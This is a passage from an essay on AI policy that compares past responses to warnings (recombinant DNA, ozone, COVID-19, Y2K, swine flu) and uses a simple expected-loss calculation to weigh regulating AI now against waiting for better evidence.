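Biologists responded much faster to recombinant DNA. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary pause in the riskiest experiments, and most laboratories complied. The field was small, few companies had invested in it, and one government agency paid for much of the research. The agency began to relax its rules within a few years, as experience suggested that the risks were lower than scientists had feared.

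The US ban on ozone-depleting aerosols was also fairly easy, because manufacturers had cheap substitutes. Replacing the same chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder. The first global limits, under the Montreal Protocol, didn't take effect until 1989, fifteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

The response to COVID-19 was the fastest in calendar time, but the danger also grew fastest. When cases double every three days, a week's delay lets them grow fivefold. A quantity that doubles every four months takes about nine months to grow fivefold. Governments accepted enormous disruption because they could watch hospitals fill up in other countries, and many already had emergency powers.

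The causes of the quicker responses varied, but it helped when few people had to agree, a cheap alternative existed, or legal powers were already in place. Advanced AI has few leading developers, but a long pause could cost them billions of dollars, there is no obvious substitute for what they are building, and no US agency has clear authority over model releases.

The year-2000 problem also had the advantage of a fixed deadline. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might treat 2000 as 1900. Companies risked breaking their own systems if they ignored this, so they had a strong reason to act before governments made them. Estimates of the worldwide cost of repairs start at about $300 billion, and little went wrong when the date arrived.

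People still disagree about whether this was an overreaction. Countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. But they may have relied less on old software and benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made. If precautions against AI succeed, people will probably have the same argument, because a prevented disaster looks much like one that was never going to happen.

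We can't tell from these five cases how often a warning deserves a response. People remember them because something dramatic happened or, for the year-2000 problem, because the predicted disaster didn't. A fair test would list every serious warning from a particular year and only then look at the outcomes.

In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed cases of needless alarm about health or the environment and judged only four to be genuine false alarms. Their list was limited to cases that critics had complained about, and the evidence on some of the other 84 was still unsettled. One of the four was the American swine flu scare of 1976, when the government vaccinated over 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine probably caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disease.

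### The case for waiting

Rules written early can target the wrong thing. In 1865 the British Parliament required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. The law was meant for heavy steam engines, but drivers of the much lighter cars that came later also needed someone walking in front until 1896.

Something similar may be happening with AI. Bengio and colleagues share Ord's concern that the shift towards inference could make training-compute thresholds less effective.

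The European Commission proposed the AI Act to deal with issues such as facial recognition, and legislators later revised it to cover models like OpenAI's GPT series. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when legislators adopted the Act, "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do". The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so it is unclear whether it covers the Hugging Face break-in. Supporters reply that regulators can still demand information, appoint outside experts and order changes, and that the Act was meant to evolve.

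Waiting makes sense when it prevents more expected loss than it causes. Suppose a rule written today has a 40% chance of targeting the wrong problem, and having to replace it would mean a loss of 50. If another year of study would remove that chance, waiting prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 50, or 20. If the expected harm during that year and the extra difficulty of acting later add up to a loss of 15, it is better to wait.

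Giving a rule an expiry date can make acting now better than waiting. If the expiry date reduces the cost of replacing the rule from 50 to 20, for example, waiting saves only 8. Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable mistakes therefore applies to laws as well as technologies.

The value of waiting also depends on how much regulators learn. If a year of study reduces the chance of a wrong target only from 40% to 35%, waiting saves 2.5 in the original example, far less than the 15 lost through delay. A government that wants to wait for better evidence therefore has good reason to pay for tests and hire people who can interpret them.
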